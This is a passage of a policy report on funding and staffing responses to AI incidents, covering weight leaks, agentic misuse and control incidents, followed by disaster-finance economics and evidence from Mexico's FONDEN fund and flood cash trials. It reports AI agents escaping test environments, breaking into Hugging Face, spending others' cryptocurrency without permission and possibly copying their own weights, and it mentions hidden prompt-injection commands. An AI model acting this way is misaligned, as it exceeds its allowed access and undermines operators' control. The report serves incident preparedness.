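# Emergency Funds, Standby Contracts and Reserve Staff for AI Incidents

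## Emergency money, standby contracts and reserve staff, and the AI incidents they might serve

Governments prepare for floods, epidemics and oil spills partly by settling beforehand who will pay for the response, who will carry it out and on what terms. They usually do this through contingency funds, standby contracts and reserve staff. Planning for emergencies that involve artificial intelligence (AI) is at an earlier stage. The US federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for AI to become part of existing incident-response doctrine. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented that passage to a May 2026 workshop of more than 400 participants held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the findings in November, still lists as future work deciding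 who is responsible for what among the developers, deployers and users of AI models.

### Money, contracts and people arranged in advance

A contingency fund is money that a government or organisation sets aside before an emergency and releases when a stated condition holds. The condition or decision that releases the money is called the trigger. For a public fund, the trigger may be a rainfall reading, a count of deaths or a minister's declaration, and people do dispute such triggers.

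Under a standby contract, a buyer and a supplier agree on terms before an emergency, and the buyer orders work when one happens. For example, a town that signs with a snow-clearing firm in September already knows in January which firm to call and what an hour of ploughing costs. The town does not have to run a tender during a blizzard, but it must still find the money for each call-out.

An organisation vets and trains the members of a reserve corps in advance, and they keep their usual jobs until it calls them up. Volunteer firefighters are a familiar example. Calling up a reserve corps is a form of surge staffing, which means bringing outside or reassigned people into a response for a short time. The alternative is standing capacity, which means staff, equipment and authority that are ready all the time, like a fire station with a paid crew on shift.

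These arrangements differ from an ordinary budget, which pays for work that an agency expects to do in a given year. An official who diverts that money to an emergency has to take it from something else, and may need permission first. These arrangements also differ from an emergency appropriation, which a legislature passes after the event. Legislators can then fit the sum to the damage, but that money isn't available until they vote.

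Incident reporting is easy to confuse with incident response because the same laws and agencies often deal with both. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. A notification gives the government information but doesn't give the victim staff or money. Even a duty to notify can take years to put into effect. A 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026), the final rule reached White House reviewers only in October 2026, a year after the deadline Congress had set.

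### Weight leaks, agentic misuse and control incidents

Three types of AI incident could call for a fast public response. One is a weight leak, which is the theft or unauthorised release of the learned numbers (weights) that make up an AI model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without its developer. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are on average more capable than models that anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this makes them attractive to thieves ranging from amateur hackers to states, and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. It also found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, so planners have had to work from scenarios. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes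 one in which a US developer pauses work on a powerful model because the safeguards are not ready. A foreign power, probably with an insider's help, copies the weights and uses them to build stronger systems.

Agentic misuse occurs when a person uses AI agents to cause harm. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. A criminal might use them to find unpatched machines, break in and collect passwords. The US National Security Agency's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly use AI to automate intrusions, and that attacks on poorly configured and unpatched networks have become larger and more frequent. One operator with many agents can attack many targets at once, so the victims may include many small organisations with no security staff.

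The official definition of a control incident dates from October 2026 and comes from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). In such an incident, one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge of it. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies treat the result as instructed, and the case is closer to agentic misuse. The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, where others write AI. Federal agencies have used the term for AI of any capability since an executive order of September 2026.

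NIST, NSA and CISA also separate control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network on its own initiative. But a control incident might instead involve an agent moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without authority. The harm can be slight. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026) covers seven incidents that OpenAI disclosed, including one in which a model spent someone else's test-network cryptocurrency. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

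The document sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. To prepare, organisations should design technical controls and ready their staff. To detect trouble, they should monitor for unexpected activity and check that the monitors themselves are sound. They should respond by collecting evidence and shutting down the activity, and recover by verifying containment before any agent resumes work. Finally, they should report the incident by coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. The agencies issued the practices after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had left test environments and entered real organisations' systems, as Johnson (2026) recounts in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The practices are mainly for companies that train or test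 agents. Voluntary guidance can recommend that a company have a shutdown mechanism and run drills, but it cannot commit public money or staff to helping the company's victims.

Responders may not know in the first days which type of incident they are facing. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company announced an autonomous attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not reveal until days later that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). If officials had needed to classify the incident before using a fund or contract, they could not have used it during those days.

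### What responders need in the first hour, day, week and month

Needs change over the first month in different ways for each type of incident. The timings for a weight leak are the least certain because they are based on scenarios and analogies with other intrusions.

| | Weight leak | Agentic misuse | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The developer blocks outgoing transfers, revokes access and preserves logs | The victim isolates machines; the model's provider suspends accounts, if it can identify them | The operator stops the agents and preserves their records |
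| First day | Forensic staff establish what left and by what route; courts order hosting companies to keep evidence or take copies down | Forensic staff and computing power for reading logs; legal orders to trace or seize the attacker's servers; alerts to likely next victims | Forensic staff search for hidden copies and for messages between agents; the operator contacts everyone whose systems the agents reached |
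| First week | Testers measure what the model can do without safeguards; officials warn exposed sectors | Patching help and new passwords for victims; public warnings | Independent checks of containment; repairs at affected third parties |
| First month | Sustained patching and monitoring; talks with other governments | Restoration of services; compensation | Compensation; a public account of the causes |

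Almost everything in the first row falls to whoever runs the affected machines, because no government fund or outside team can arrive within the hour. What the people on site can do depends on earlier preparation. Saul (2026), who manages the incident-response team for customers of Amazon's cloud business, advised organisations to draw up a containment decision tree beforehand, showing what they can isolate without breaking production and the likely consequences of doing nothing.

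Outside help matters from the first day of an incident. If a model is slipping out of its developer's control, Wasil and colleagues want the federal government, within 48 hours, to halt the model's development, secure its weights and convene AI and national security experts. To do this, the government must already have the legal power to order the halt, people able to secure a data centre, and a list of experts who will respond when called.

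Computing power is a less obvious need. Hugging Face's defenders had more than 17,000 log entries to analyse, and The Stack, a technology news site, reported that guardrails on commercial US models hindered them because they could not distinguish incident responders from attackers. The defenders ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines instead. SANS, a security training organisation, has since asked other firms whether they could switch to computing capacity they control, without first going through procurement, if a provider's model refused to process the evidence during an incident. A smaller victim probably could not, so a standby contract for computing power, with a suitable model already installed, would suit this need well.

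By the end of the first week, the work has spread from the original site to everyone exposed to the same weakness. Patching is routine for a large firm, but a rural hospital or a town water utility may need someone to come and do it. Public warnings also need care. *Effective Communications Key to Handling Services Issues* (Hale, 2026) describes CISA and FBI guidance that service providers should send clear and timely messages during outages while respecting containment and law enforcement. These aims can conflict, because a warning that names the weakness helps defenders close it but also shows other attackers where to look.

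Compensation comes last because it depends on facts that take time to establish. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), days after the intrusion, it was still assessing whether the agents had reached any partner or customer data. But some victims cannot wait for a finding of fault. A clinic that has lost its booking system needs cash to stay open, and an advance that the government later recovers from the responsible party would help it more than a settlement the following year.

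### Why nobody can recall copied weights

Weights are files that can be copied, and each copy runs on any sufficiently powerful hardware without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot stop it by suspending an account or switching off a server. A court can order a known hosting company to delete a copy, but it cannot serve an order on an unidentified holder. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on models whose developers publish the weights, says such models come with "no undo button". The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that safeguards on released weights are relatively easy to remove, and concludes that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public. The same holds for stolen weights once the thief passes them on.

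Containment quickly becomes less likely as the number of holders grows. If investigators have a 90 per cent chance of getting any one holder to delete a copy, and each attempt is independent, the chance of removing every copy is about 35 per cent with ten holders (0.9 to the tenth power) and about half of one per cent with fifty. The 90 per cent figure is an assumption, and a generous one if the holder is a hostile state.

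A fast response can therefore still contain a theft, but only while the transfer is running or a single thief holds the only stolen copy. After that, it gives responders more time to find out what the model can do, warn the organisations most exposed, and fix the weaknesses it would exploit before someone uses it. Wasil and colleagues conclude that most preparation for a theft should go into preventing it, since the weights cannot be "unreleased". They are right that prevention should come first, but a government that has prepared only for prevention will have nothing ready if it fails, when early warning would still help those whose systems are exposed.

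The other types are easier to contain. A provider can cut off a criminal who rents its model, but not one who runs a downloaded copy. An operator can stop its own agents unless they have copied themselves elsewhere, in which case the control incident is also a weight leak. This risk is presumably why NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to pay particular attention to channels through which agents could copy model weights.

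### Small early bills and scarce people

The first week of an AI incident may cost little by the standards of public emergencies. Forty specialists working twelve-hour days for a week, at an assumed $500 an hour, would cost about $1.7 million, less than a hundredth of what a closed model costs to develop. Larger costs come later and grow with the number of victims. If 10,000 small organisations each needed $5,000 of repair work, the repairs alone would cost $50 million.

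Finding the forty specialists is harder. They need to understand both network intrusions and the behaviour of AI agents, and when a model causes an incident, many of the people who know it best work for the company that made it. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, both to test their models and to respond to incidents. The critics ask why the companies do not use established incident-response firms, which suggests that the shortage is partly the companies' choice. AI can also help a small team do more. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists AI-assisted reconstruction of the attack among the measures that worked at Hugging Face. Neither established firms nor AI would help much if incidents coincided. SANS asks firms whether they have rehearsed two or more severe incidents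 in the same week, and a country that relied on one or two expert teams would need to consider the same question.

An emergency fund on its own would probably do little in the early phase of an incident, when speed counts most, because money released on the first day cannot train anyone by the second. It can pay people whom a government has already found, vetted and put under contract. Governments therefore need to decide which mechanisms, alone or together, fit a weight leak, an agent attack or a control incident. They also need to decide whether a minister, an independent body or a rule based on a measured threshold should trigger the release of resources. Such a rule would need a metric, and NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores for control incidents as future work.

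## The economics of committing money before an emergency

A government without an emergency fund can still pay for an emergency by moving money from other budgets, borrowing, raising taxes or appealing for help. The case for arranging money beforehand depends on what goes wrong when a government does these things during a crisis, and on whether preventing those problems costs less than the problems themselves.

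### Why bargaining during a crisis goes badly

Clarke and Dercon (2016), in *Dull Disasters?*, argue that governments should settle three things before a disaster: a coordinated plan for the response, a fast, evidence-based way to make decisions, and money on standby to carry out the plan. They call the usual alternative begging-bowl finance. After a flood, local officials plead with the national government, which may plead with foreign donors, and the damage grows while everyone decides how much to give. Because nobody has said in advance who will bear which losses, agencies have a reason to exaggerate the crisis. Donors know this and discount what they hear. Towns also have little reason to write good emergency plans when they can't tell whether anyone will fund them.

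The money also tends to come late. In *Solving Commitment Problems in Disaster Risk Finance*, Clarke and Wren-Lewis (2016) model several donors who care about the same victims and whose money does more good if given at once than if given late. Each donor would prefer that another paid, and a donor that waits can see what the others gave and top up the rest. With enough donors, a stable outcome is for all of them to wait, even though the delay makes the help more expensive. They cite an estimate that responding early to an extreme drought is about three times as cost-effective as responding late. An AI incident could produce the same delay among a developer, a cloud provider, their insurers and several public agencies.

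Mexico's disaster fund, FONDEN, set out beforehand which public roads, schools and hospitals it would rebuild and what share it would pay. This gave state governments a motive to inflate their losses, so the federal government hired independent assessors. It oversaw them jointly with its reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, which would lose money if the assessors overstated the damage. Clarke and Dercon see the main lesson as being that finance should hold a plan together, and that buying a clever financial product does not replace having a plan.

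A plan can be wrong, and they accept that governments will always need a back-up for events nobody foresaw. They also limit their case to natural hazards and warn against applying it directly to crises caused by conflict. An attack by people who adapt to the defence resembles conflict in some ways, so the argument needs testing before anyone applies it to AI.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

Committing money in advance also means promising not to pay more than the agreed amount, and that promise is hard to keep when victims are on television. Suppose a company faces a 10 per cent chance each year of an incident that would cost it $100 million. Better security would cost $4 million a year and halve that chance, saving the company $5 million a year on average, so it is worth buying. Now suppose the company expects the government to cover $80 million of any loss. Better security then saves the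 company only $1 million a year (5 per cent of $20 million), so the company doesn't buy it. The country is $1 million a year worse off on average and has twice as many incidents.

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. When the cause is a well-meaning rescuer who cannot refuse to help, economists call it the Samaritan's dilemma, a term from James Buchanan. In Clarke and Wren-Lewis' model, the rescuer's help guarantees the victim a minimum income whether or not he prepared. The damage is greatest when the rescuer is moderately generous, because people who expect little help protect themselves, and a very generous rescuer would have chosen to cover the whole loss anyway.

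There is some evidence that the prospect of rescue discourages precaution. *Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma* describes work by Paul Raschky and Manijeh Schwindt, who examined 5,089 natural disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012 and found that past foreign aid weakened recipients' incentives to protect themselves. Michel-Kerjan and Volkman Wise (2011) argue that rescues in the United States also become more generous over time, because victims expect at least as much as previous victims received and politicians gain by giving more. If they are right, the first public rescue after an AI incident will affect the cost of later ones, because developers and their customers will expect at least as much.

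In the model, a contingency fund can increase the total amount a government spends. If the government can raise relief money cheaply and spend it freely, it will be more generous after a disaster, and people who foresee this may stop protecting themselves. Clarke and Wren-Lewis therefore favour tying the release of money to the size of the disaster and making it hard to spend more. A large AI fund that officials could use at will might do harm that a smaller fund with fixed purposes would not.

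Coate (1995), in *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy*, proposes giving people insurance beforehand instead of leaving them to rely on charity afterwards. People with adequate cover do not need a rescue, so others are less tempted to provide one. The form of the subsidy matters, however. India's crop insurance programme capped the premium that farmers paid, so a farmer at the cap saved nothing by reducing his risk further. Clarke and Wren-Lewis conclude that this builds the Samaritan's dilemma into the scheme.

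### Risk layering and the price of a quiet year

Most disaster-finance plans use several sources of money, each for losses of a different frequency. This is risk layering. Clarke, Mahul and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Sovereign Disaster Risk Finance Strategies*, give a formula for choosing between the sources. Each source has a standing cost, *a*, which the government pays every year for each dollar it keeps available, and a usage cost, *b*, which it pays only when it spends that dollar. If the government needs the dollar once in *R* years, it pays the standing cost *R* times for every use:

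average cost per dollar used = *a* × *R* + *b*

A reserve's standing cost comes from the gap between the interest a government pays on its debt and the interest it earns on idle cash. If those rates are, for example, 6 per cent and 2 per cent, *a* is about 3.8 cents and *b* about 96 cents, discounted to the start of the year. A reserve dollar then costs about $1.08 per use if it is needed every three years and about $2.85 if it is needed every fifty. Insurance has no separate standing cost in the formula, which assumes that the premium is a fixed multiple of the expected payout. If the insurer charges 1.5 times that payout, each dollar received costs $1.50 on average, however rare the loss. The reserve is therefore cheaper than insurance only for losses that occur more often than about once every 14 years.

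Contingent credit, a loan agreed in advance that the borrower can draw once a stated condition holds, fits between reserves and insurance. In a worked example for an imaginary small island state, Clarke and colleagues find that the cheapest combination is reserves for losses up to the size expected once every 3.4 years, contingent credit for losses from there up to the size expected once every 13.7 years, and insurance for anything larger.

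The World Bank's version is the Catastrophe Deferred Drawdown Option, or Cat DDO. According to the World Bank's *IBRD Development Policy Loan with Catastrophe Deferred Drawdown Option (Cat DDO)* (2024), a country first needs sound economic policies and a satisfactory programme for managing disaster risk. It can draw the loan at any time in three years after a trigger, typically its own declaration of a state of emergency, and can renew the arrangement for up to 15 years. The limit is $1 billion or 0.5 per cent of GDP, whichever is less. The 2024 terms included a fee of 0.5 per cent at the start and 0.25 per cent at each renewal, but the World Bank's *IBRD Financial Products* now lists a single fee of 0.25 per cent and no renewal fee. Beyond the fees, a country that has used up its allowance of cheap World Bank loans gives up part of that allowance to keep the line open. The Cat DDO covers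 natural disasters and public health emergencies with a biological cause, so an AI incident would not qualify by itself.

For the rarest losses, a government can buy insurance or arrange a catastrophe bond. Investors in the bond put up money and earn a high return, but lose some or all of it if the specified disaster happens. Jamaica's newest bond, described in the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), provides $200 million of hurricane cover for four years. The previous bond paid out its full $150 million after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, and the calculation agent confirmed the payout nine days after landfall. Investors in the new bond receive 6.75 per cent a year for bearing the hurricane risk, and their expected loss is 2.48 per cent a year.

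The table compares the three sources for $100 million of cover.

| Source | Cost if nothing happens | Position after the money is spent |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | $4 million a year, with the four-point interest gap assumed above | The government has to refill it |
| Cat DDO | $250,000, once | The government repays the loan with interest |
| Catastrophe bond, at Jamaica's risk margin | $6.75 million a year | Nothing to repay, but the government needs new cover |

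Jamaica's price for its bond is about 2.7 times the expected payout, compared with 1.5 in the worked case. At the interest rates assumed here, that makes a reserve cheaper for losses that occur at least once every 47 years or so. The bond's expected loss equals one full payout every 40 years, so a reserve might have cost Jamaica slightly less on average. But the bond protects the country in its worst year and keeps the money out of politicians' reach. Clarke and Dercon note that people always press to spend large idle reserves on something else.

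Failing to arrange money in advance can also be expensive, depending on where the government finds it afterwards. The Financial Protection Forum describes a model of Jamaica's economy in which paying for reconstruction out of maintenance and operations money cost three times as much as insurance, while insurance cost slightly more than raising taxes. Layering is therefore most useful for money needed immediately, before a government can change its taxes. The formula takes the amount of emergency spending as given, so a government cannot use it to decide how large a response is worth paying for.

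### Basis risk

Jamaica's bond has a parametric trigger, so it pays when a measurement reaches a preset threshold. Jamaica and its waters are divided into 19 boxes on a map, and a payout depends on a storm's central air pressure as it crosses one of them. The bond can therefore pay without anyone inspecting the damage. But a storm could cause severe floods without its pressure falling low enough to trigger a payout, or trigger one and do little harm. This mismatch between payouts and damage is called basis risk.

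Buyers of parametric insurance get less for their premium when the policy fails to pay out in some disasters. Suppose a policy costs 1.5 times its expected payout and pays out as often as disasters happen, but misses one disaster in three. Each dollar of premium returns 67 cents on average, and only 44 cents of that arrives when there is a disaster. The one-in-three figure is realistic, since Clarke and Dercon report it from a rough analysis of weather insurance for Indian farmers.

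Most insurers and governments that sponsor catastrophe bonds to obtain cover choose accuracy over speed. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) found that 81 per cent of the money raised that quarter was in bonds that pay according to the sponsor's actual losses, and just over 3 per cent was in purely parametric bonds. An AI fund would face the same choice, but with poorer ways to measure harm. A count of affected machines might be quick to obtain, but it could be a poor guide to harm because one compromised hospital may matter more than ten thousand infected home routers.

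### When to act on a warning

Suppose a security team sees signs that model weights may be leaving a data centre. Acting now costs *C* whether or not the warning is true. Waiting costs nothing if it is false, but if it is true, waiting costs *L*, the loss that early action would have avoided. If the warning has probability *p* of being true, waiting costs *p* × *L* on average. Acting is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

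*p* > *C*/*L*

If acting costs $2 million and would avoid a loss of $40 million, the threshold for acting is a 5 per cent chance (2/40) that the warning is true. Responders should therefore act on many warnings that turn out to be false. With a hundred warnings, each 10 per cent likely to be true, acting every time costs $200 million, while waiting every time costs $400 million on average. About ninety of the hundred responses will have been unnecessary. The threshold should be agreed in advance because an official who had to defend each of those ninety separately would soon become reluctant to act.

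*L* includes only the loss that action can still prevent. Once several people hold copies of stolen weights, an emergency shutdown at the developer prevents much less harm. If the shutdown would prevent only $10 million of harm, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. *C* should include the cost of interrupting a healthy service and of making people less willing to believe the next alarm. The rule also ignores the value of waiting for better information, which can be considerable when a few hours' delay does little damage but is small while a transfer is still running.

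### How large a fund, and how many experts

Consider a fund that pays $10 million for each AI incident, in a country that has two incidents a year on average. These are invented figures. If incidents are independent and happen at a steady average rate, their number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. A $40 million fund, refilled every January, can pay for four. The chance of five or more is

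1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 + 2/3) = 1 − 7e⁻² ≈ 0.053

The five terms in brackets correspond to zero, one, two, three and four incidents. The fund runs short in about one year in 19, although it holds twice the average annual bill.

AI incidents may not be independent, because many organisations use the same few models and the same software around them. Suppose that four years in five are quiet, with one incident on average, and one in five is bad, with an average of six because attackers have found a shared flaw. The $40 million fund now runs short in nearly 15 per cent of years, and getting back to roughly 5 per cent takes a fund of $70 million. A planner who looked only at average spending would miss this added risk, because the overall average is still two incidents a year.

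The number of experts to keep on retainer is a similar problem, which economists teach with the example of a newspaper seller who must order copies before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose that a retained expert whom nobody needs costs $20,000, and that each expert who is missing when needed costs $180,000 in extra damage. Adding one more expert is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing that person, multiplied by $180,000, exceeds the chance of not needing them, multiplied by $20,000. The two sides balance when the chance of need is 10 per cent. The government should therefore retain enough people to meet demand in 90 per cent of years:

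180,000 / (180,000 + 20,000) = 0.9

If peak demand is 40 experts or fewer in nine years out of ten, the government should keep 40 on standby, even if a typical year needs only ten. The result depends heavily on the cost of a missing expert, which is the harder number to estimate. If that cost is $1.98 million instead of $180,000, the government should keep enough experts to cover 99 per cent of years. It should also keep more if incidents are correlated, because they create demand for the same people in the same week.

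### How well the assumptions fit AI

Jamaica's bond can be priced because modellers can estimate how often hurricanes of a given strength cross the island. AI incidents have almost no loss history, which affects even the simple fund above. If planners think the true average is equally likely to be one or three incidents a year, their best estimate is still two, but the chance that $40 million will run short rises from 5 to about 9 per cent.

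Artemis (2026) reports that first-time sponsors of catastrophe bonds in the first half of 2026 paid investors a spread multiple 38 per cent higher on average than established sponsors did, because they lacked a track record. Their bonds mostly covered familiar risks, and a new kind of risk would probably cost more. Investors do accept some human and digital threats. Artemis' *Q1 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) lists a $134.5 million terrorism bond for Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer, and Reinsurance News (2026) mentions a $35 million deal covering cloud outages. Both are tiny in a market of more than $65 billion. For now, a government would probably have to bear the rarest AI losses itself. The lower layers are easier to start with, because a government can set up a reserve without finding an investor willing to price the risk. The *C*/*L* rule can also work with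 rough estimates, since officials only need to judge whether a probability is above or below the threshold.

Correlated losses are a deeper problem for private insurers, who rely on most customers not claiming at once. Shavell, who studies the economics of disaster relief, argues that when private cover is limited because sharing the risk more widely isn't worth the cost, government relief is justified only if it provides public goods. This is a useful test for an AI fund. A patch, a public warning or a forensic report helps everyone exposed to the same flaw, and no single victim has reason to pay its full cost. Reimbursing a large developer for lost revenue would fail the test.

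Unlike hurricanes, attackers can read a fund's rules and plan around them. If a fund pays out when an attack reaches 1,000 machines, an attacker may stop at 900. An attacker may also stage a conspicuous attack to use up the retained experts before the real one begins. A fund that reimbursed ransoms would encourage larger demands. Governments can keep the exact thresholds secret, hold back part of the money and staff for a second incident, and let an official release resources even when an attack stays below the threshold. Each of these measures gives up some of the predictability that makes committing resources in advance attractive.

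Moral hazard is probably also worse with AI, because a developer chooses how closely to monitor its agents and how well to guard its weights, whereas Jamaica cannot influence a hurricane's air pressure. The standard remedy is a deductible, the part of a loss that the insured party must bear before anyone else pays. In the earlier example, the company could halve a 10 per cent risk of a $100 million loss by spending $4 million a year on security. It would do so only if its own share of the loss exceeded $80 million, the point at which cutting the risk by 5 percentage points is worth $4 million a year. Even a seemingly strict deductible of $5 million would not change its decision.

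Cost recovery may work better when the victims are outsiders. The fund pays them at once and later bills the developer whose model caused the damage. If the fund expects to recover the full $100 million in nine cases out of ten, the developer's expected share is $90 million, and the security is worth buying. It isn't worth buying if recovery succeeds only half the time. Success depends on proving whose model was responsible and on the developer having enough money to pay, so the incentive would be much weaker for a small company with few assets. Developers that expect a bill also have a reason to conceal incidents at the stage when responders most need to hear about them. A government could reduce the bill for companies that report within hours, as long as the remaining share is large enough to make prevention worth paying for.

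## Experiments and field evidence on disaster payments made by rule

Economists can use models to explain why money arranged in advance might do more good than money raised in a crisis, but they need data from real disasters to measure the difference. Some of the best evidence comes from Mexico, whose disaster fund, FONDEN, gave reconstruction money only to municipalities that met measured criteria. This let economists compare municipalities on either side of the threshold. Aid agencies have since run trials in which flood victims receive the same sum either early or late.

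### FONDEN's rainfall rule

The Mexican government created FONDEN in 1996 to rebuild public infrastructure and low-income housing after disasters. According to del Valle's *Saving Lives with Pre-arranged Disaster Aid*, FONDEN paid for small, frequent losses from a budget of about $800 million. For rarer losses, it bought several catastrophe bonds and $400 million of reinsurance that covered yearly payouts above $1 billion.

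From 2004 a municipality qualified for FONDEN money if a day's rain at any of its representative weather stations reached the 90th percentile of maximum daily rainfall for that month. It could also qualify through flooding or sustained winds above 80 kilometres an hour. The amount paid depended on a committee of federal and state officials, who inspected the damage and priced the repairs. For state-owned property, FONDEN usually paid half the cost.

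That inspection took time, and the median wait between disaster and first payment was 38 days. The mean was 75 days because some municipalities waited far longer than most. In 2009 the fund began to approve money for clinics and other critical infrastructure as soon as the National Water Authority had verified the event.

### Comparing towns on either side of the line

Suppose the threshold for July is 80 millimetres of rain in a day. A town with 81 millimetres qualifies for a payment and a town with 79 does not, although their storms were almost identical. Such towns fall on one side of the line or the other largely by chance, so if the two groups fare differently afterwards, the money is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression-discontinuity design.

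In Mexico, a town with too little rain could still qualify through flooding or wind, so the rainfall threshold did not fully determine which towns qualified. Del Valle therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the design, which divides the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the share of towns that qualified. In an invented example, if crossing the threshold raised that share from 30 to 80 per cent and night-time brightness by 3 per cent, the estimated effect of qualifying would be 3/0.5, or 6 per cent.

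*Rules for Recovery* (del Valle, de Janvry and Sadoulet, 2020) used night lights to track economic recovery and found that eligible municipalities were 6 per cent brighter for a year after a disaster. The gains probably went mostly to less resilient places, and the rules also helped to protect the money from political abuse. Brightness is only a proxy for output, however. An earlier paper on the fund, *Insuring Growth*, put the gain in local economic activity at 2 to 4 per cent in the first year, with some effect for up to a year and a half. Both papers found a temporary boost, but its size is less certain than its direction.

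The effect on deaths lasted longer. Del Valle used Mexico's death records from 2000 to 2017 to compare each municipality's death rate after a disaster with its rate in the same calendar months two years earlier, which removes seasonal patterns. Over the first eight months, qualifying for FONDEN lowered the death rate by 0.81 per 1,000 person-years, or about 27 fewer deaths in a town of 50,000 people. This offset the entire rise in deaths that followed a disaster, and over two years the reduction still offset about 75 per cent of the rise.

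Money for roads and buildings seems to have saved lives by restoring people's access to doctors. Deaths fell mainly from illnesses that respond to basic, free medical care, among adults aged 50 or over, and in municipalities that had plenty of public clinics before the disaster. Del Valle roughly calculates that FONDEN saved 18,104 lives a year at about $43,000 each, and that the benefits were at least 4.9 times the cost. Calculating a national total like this requires assuming that the effect near the threshold also holds for municipalities far above it. The abstract of the published version, *Saving Lives with Indexed Disaster Funds* (2024), makes the more modest claim that faster reconstruction can "significantly mitigate" the deaths, and gives no percentage.

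The brightness and mortality results don't isolate the effect of speed. Municipalities that missed the threshold appear to have received no extra federal money. They had to take funds from other budgets, which involved a long administrative process, and the law required them to put some projects out to tender. The results therefore compare a package of guaranteed money, fixed rules and ready procedures with whatever a local government could find for itself.

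FONDEN stopped operating in 2020, when the government diverted its money to pandemic relief, and responsibility for disaster response passed to the states. Clarke and Dercon had described this pressure on idle reserves. FONDEN's rules limited what a governor could take from the fund but did not bind the federal government, which owned it. Del Valle's results suggest that the change led to more deaths, because places that relied on local money had recovered more slowly, but his data end three years before the closure.

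### Cash before the flood peak

A more ambitious use of a measured trigger is to send money before the damage happens. In July 2020 the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food-aid agency, sent 23,434 poor households along Bangladesh's Jamuna River enough money for about two weeks of food. Pople, Hill and colleagues describe the two-stage trigger in *The Importance of Being Early* (2026). On 4 July a ten-day forecast of severe flooding prompted staff to start checking names and mobile-money accounts. On 11 July a second forecast released the cash, and the first payments went out three days later. After the previous severe flood, in 2019, similar aid arrived 100 days after the peak.

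WFP did not randomise these payments. It had time to contract only one mobile-money company, bKash, so households on the same lists without a working bKash account received nothing and became the comparison group. Ten to 12 weeks after the transfer, surveyors telephoned 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded. The groups were similar in most respects, but the recipients had slightly more schooling, and the researchers had no earlier data on income or assets to check for other differences.

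About 80 per cent of the excluded households said their children had eaten three meals the day before, and the figure for recipients was 4 percentage points higher. Life satisfaction was 2.0 out of 10 among excluded households and 2.4 among recipients. Recipients were also more likely to have moved livestock to safety (21 per cent against 17 per cent). The cash had no clear effect on the main index of adult diet, on borrowing or on money from relatives.

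Five months after the payment, 1,441 households answered questions about food during the flood. Among those that had not received the cash, 29 per cent recalled an adult going a whole day without eating, and the share among recipients was 18 percentage points lower. By then, the gaps between the two groups in children's meals and life satisfaction had closed. The gap in adult diets had grown, with recipients' food score almost the same as non-recipients' at three months but 14 per cent higher at five. This is hard to explain and is a reason not to rely on any single outcome.

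An unexpected payment in flood season is itself a kind of warning, so some of the benefit may have come from the message rather than the money. Only 60 per cent of the comparison group said they had received any warning. Pople and colleagues also tested whether each extra day of notice helped, and found small gains in children's meals and life satisfaction, but neither remained statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Because the comparison households received no cash from the programme, the study cannot show whether early money does more than the same money later.

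### The same sum, early or late

Three randomised trials address that question. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) covers the trials in Nepal and Bangladesh, and *Anticipatory cash transfer for climate resilience* (Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues, 2023) covers the one in north-east Nigeria. In each trial, both groups received flood warnings and the same amount of cash.

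| | Nepal, 2022 | Bangladesh, 2024 | Nigeria, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households surveyed | 2,212 | 4,721 | 1,450 |
| Unit of randomisation | 138 villages | 300 villages | Households within six communities |
| Payment | $115 | $41 | About $400 |
| Early group | From two days after the flood peak | From two days before the peak | 27 July |
| Late group | About six weeks after the peak | About a month after the peak | 7 November |

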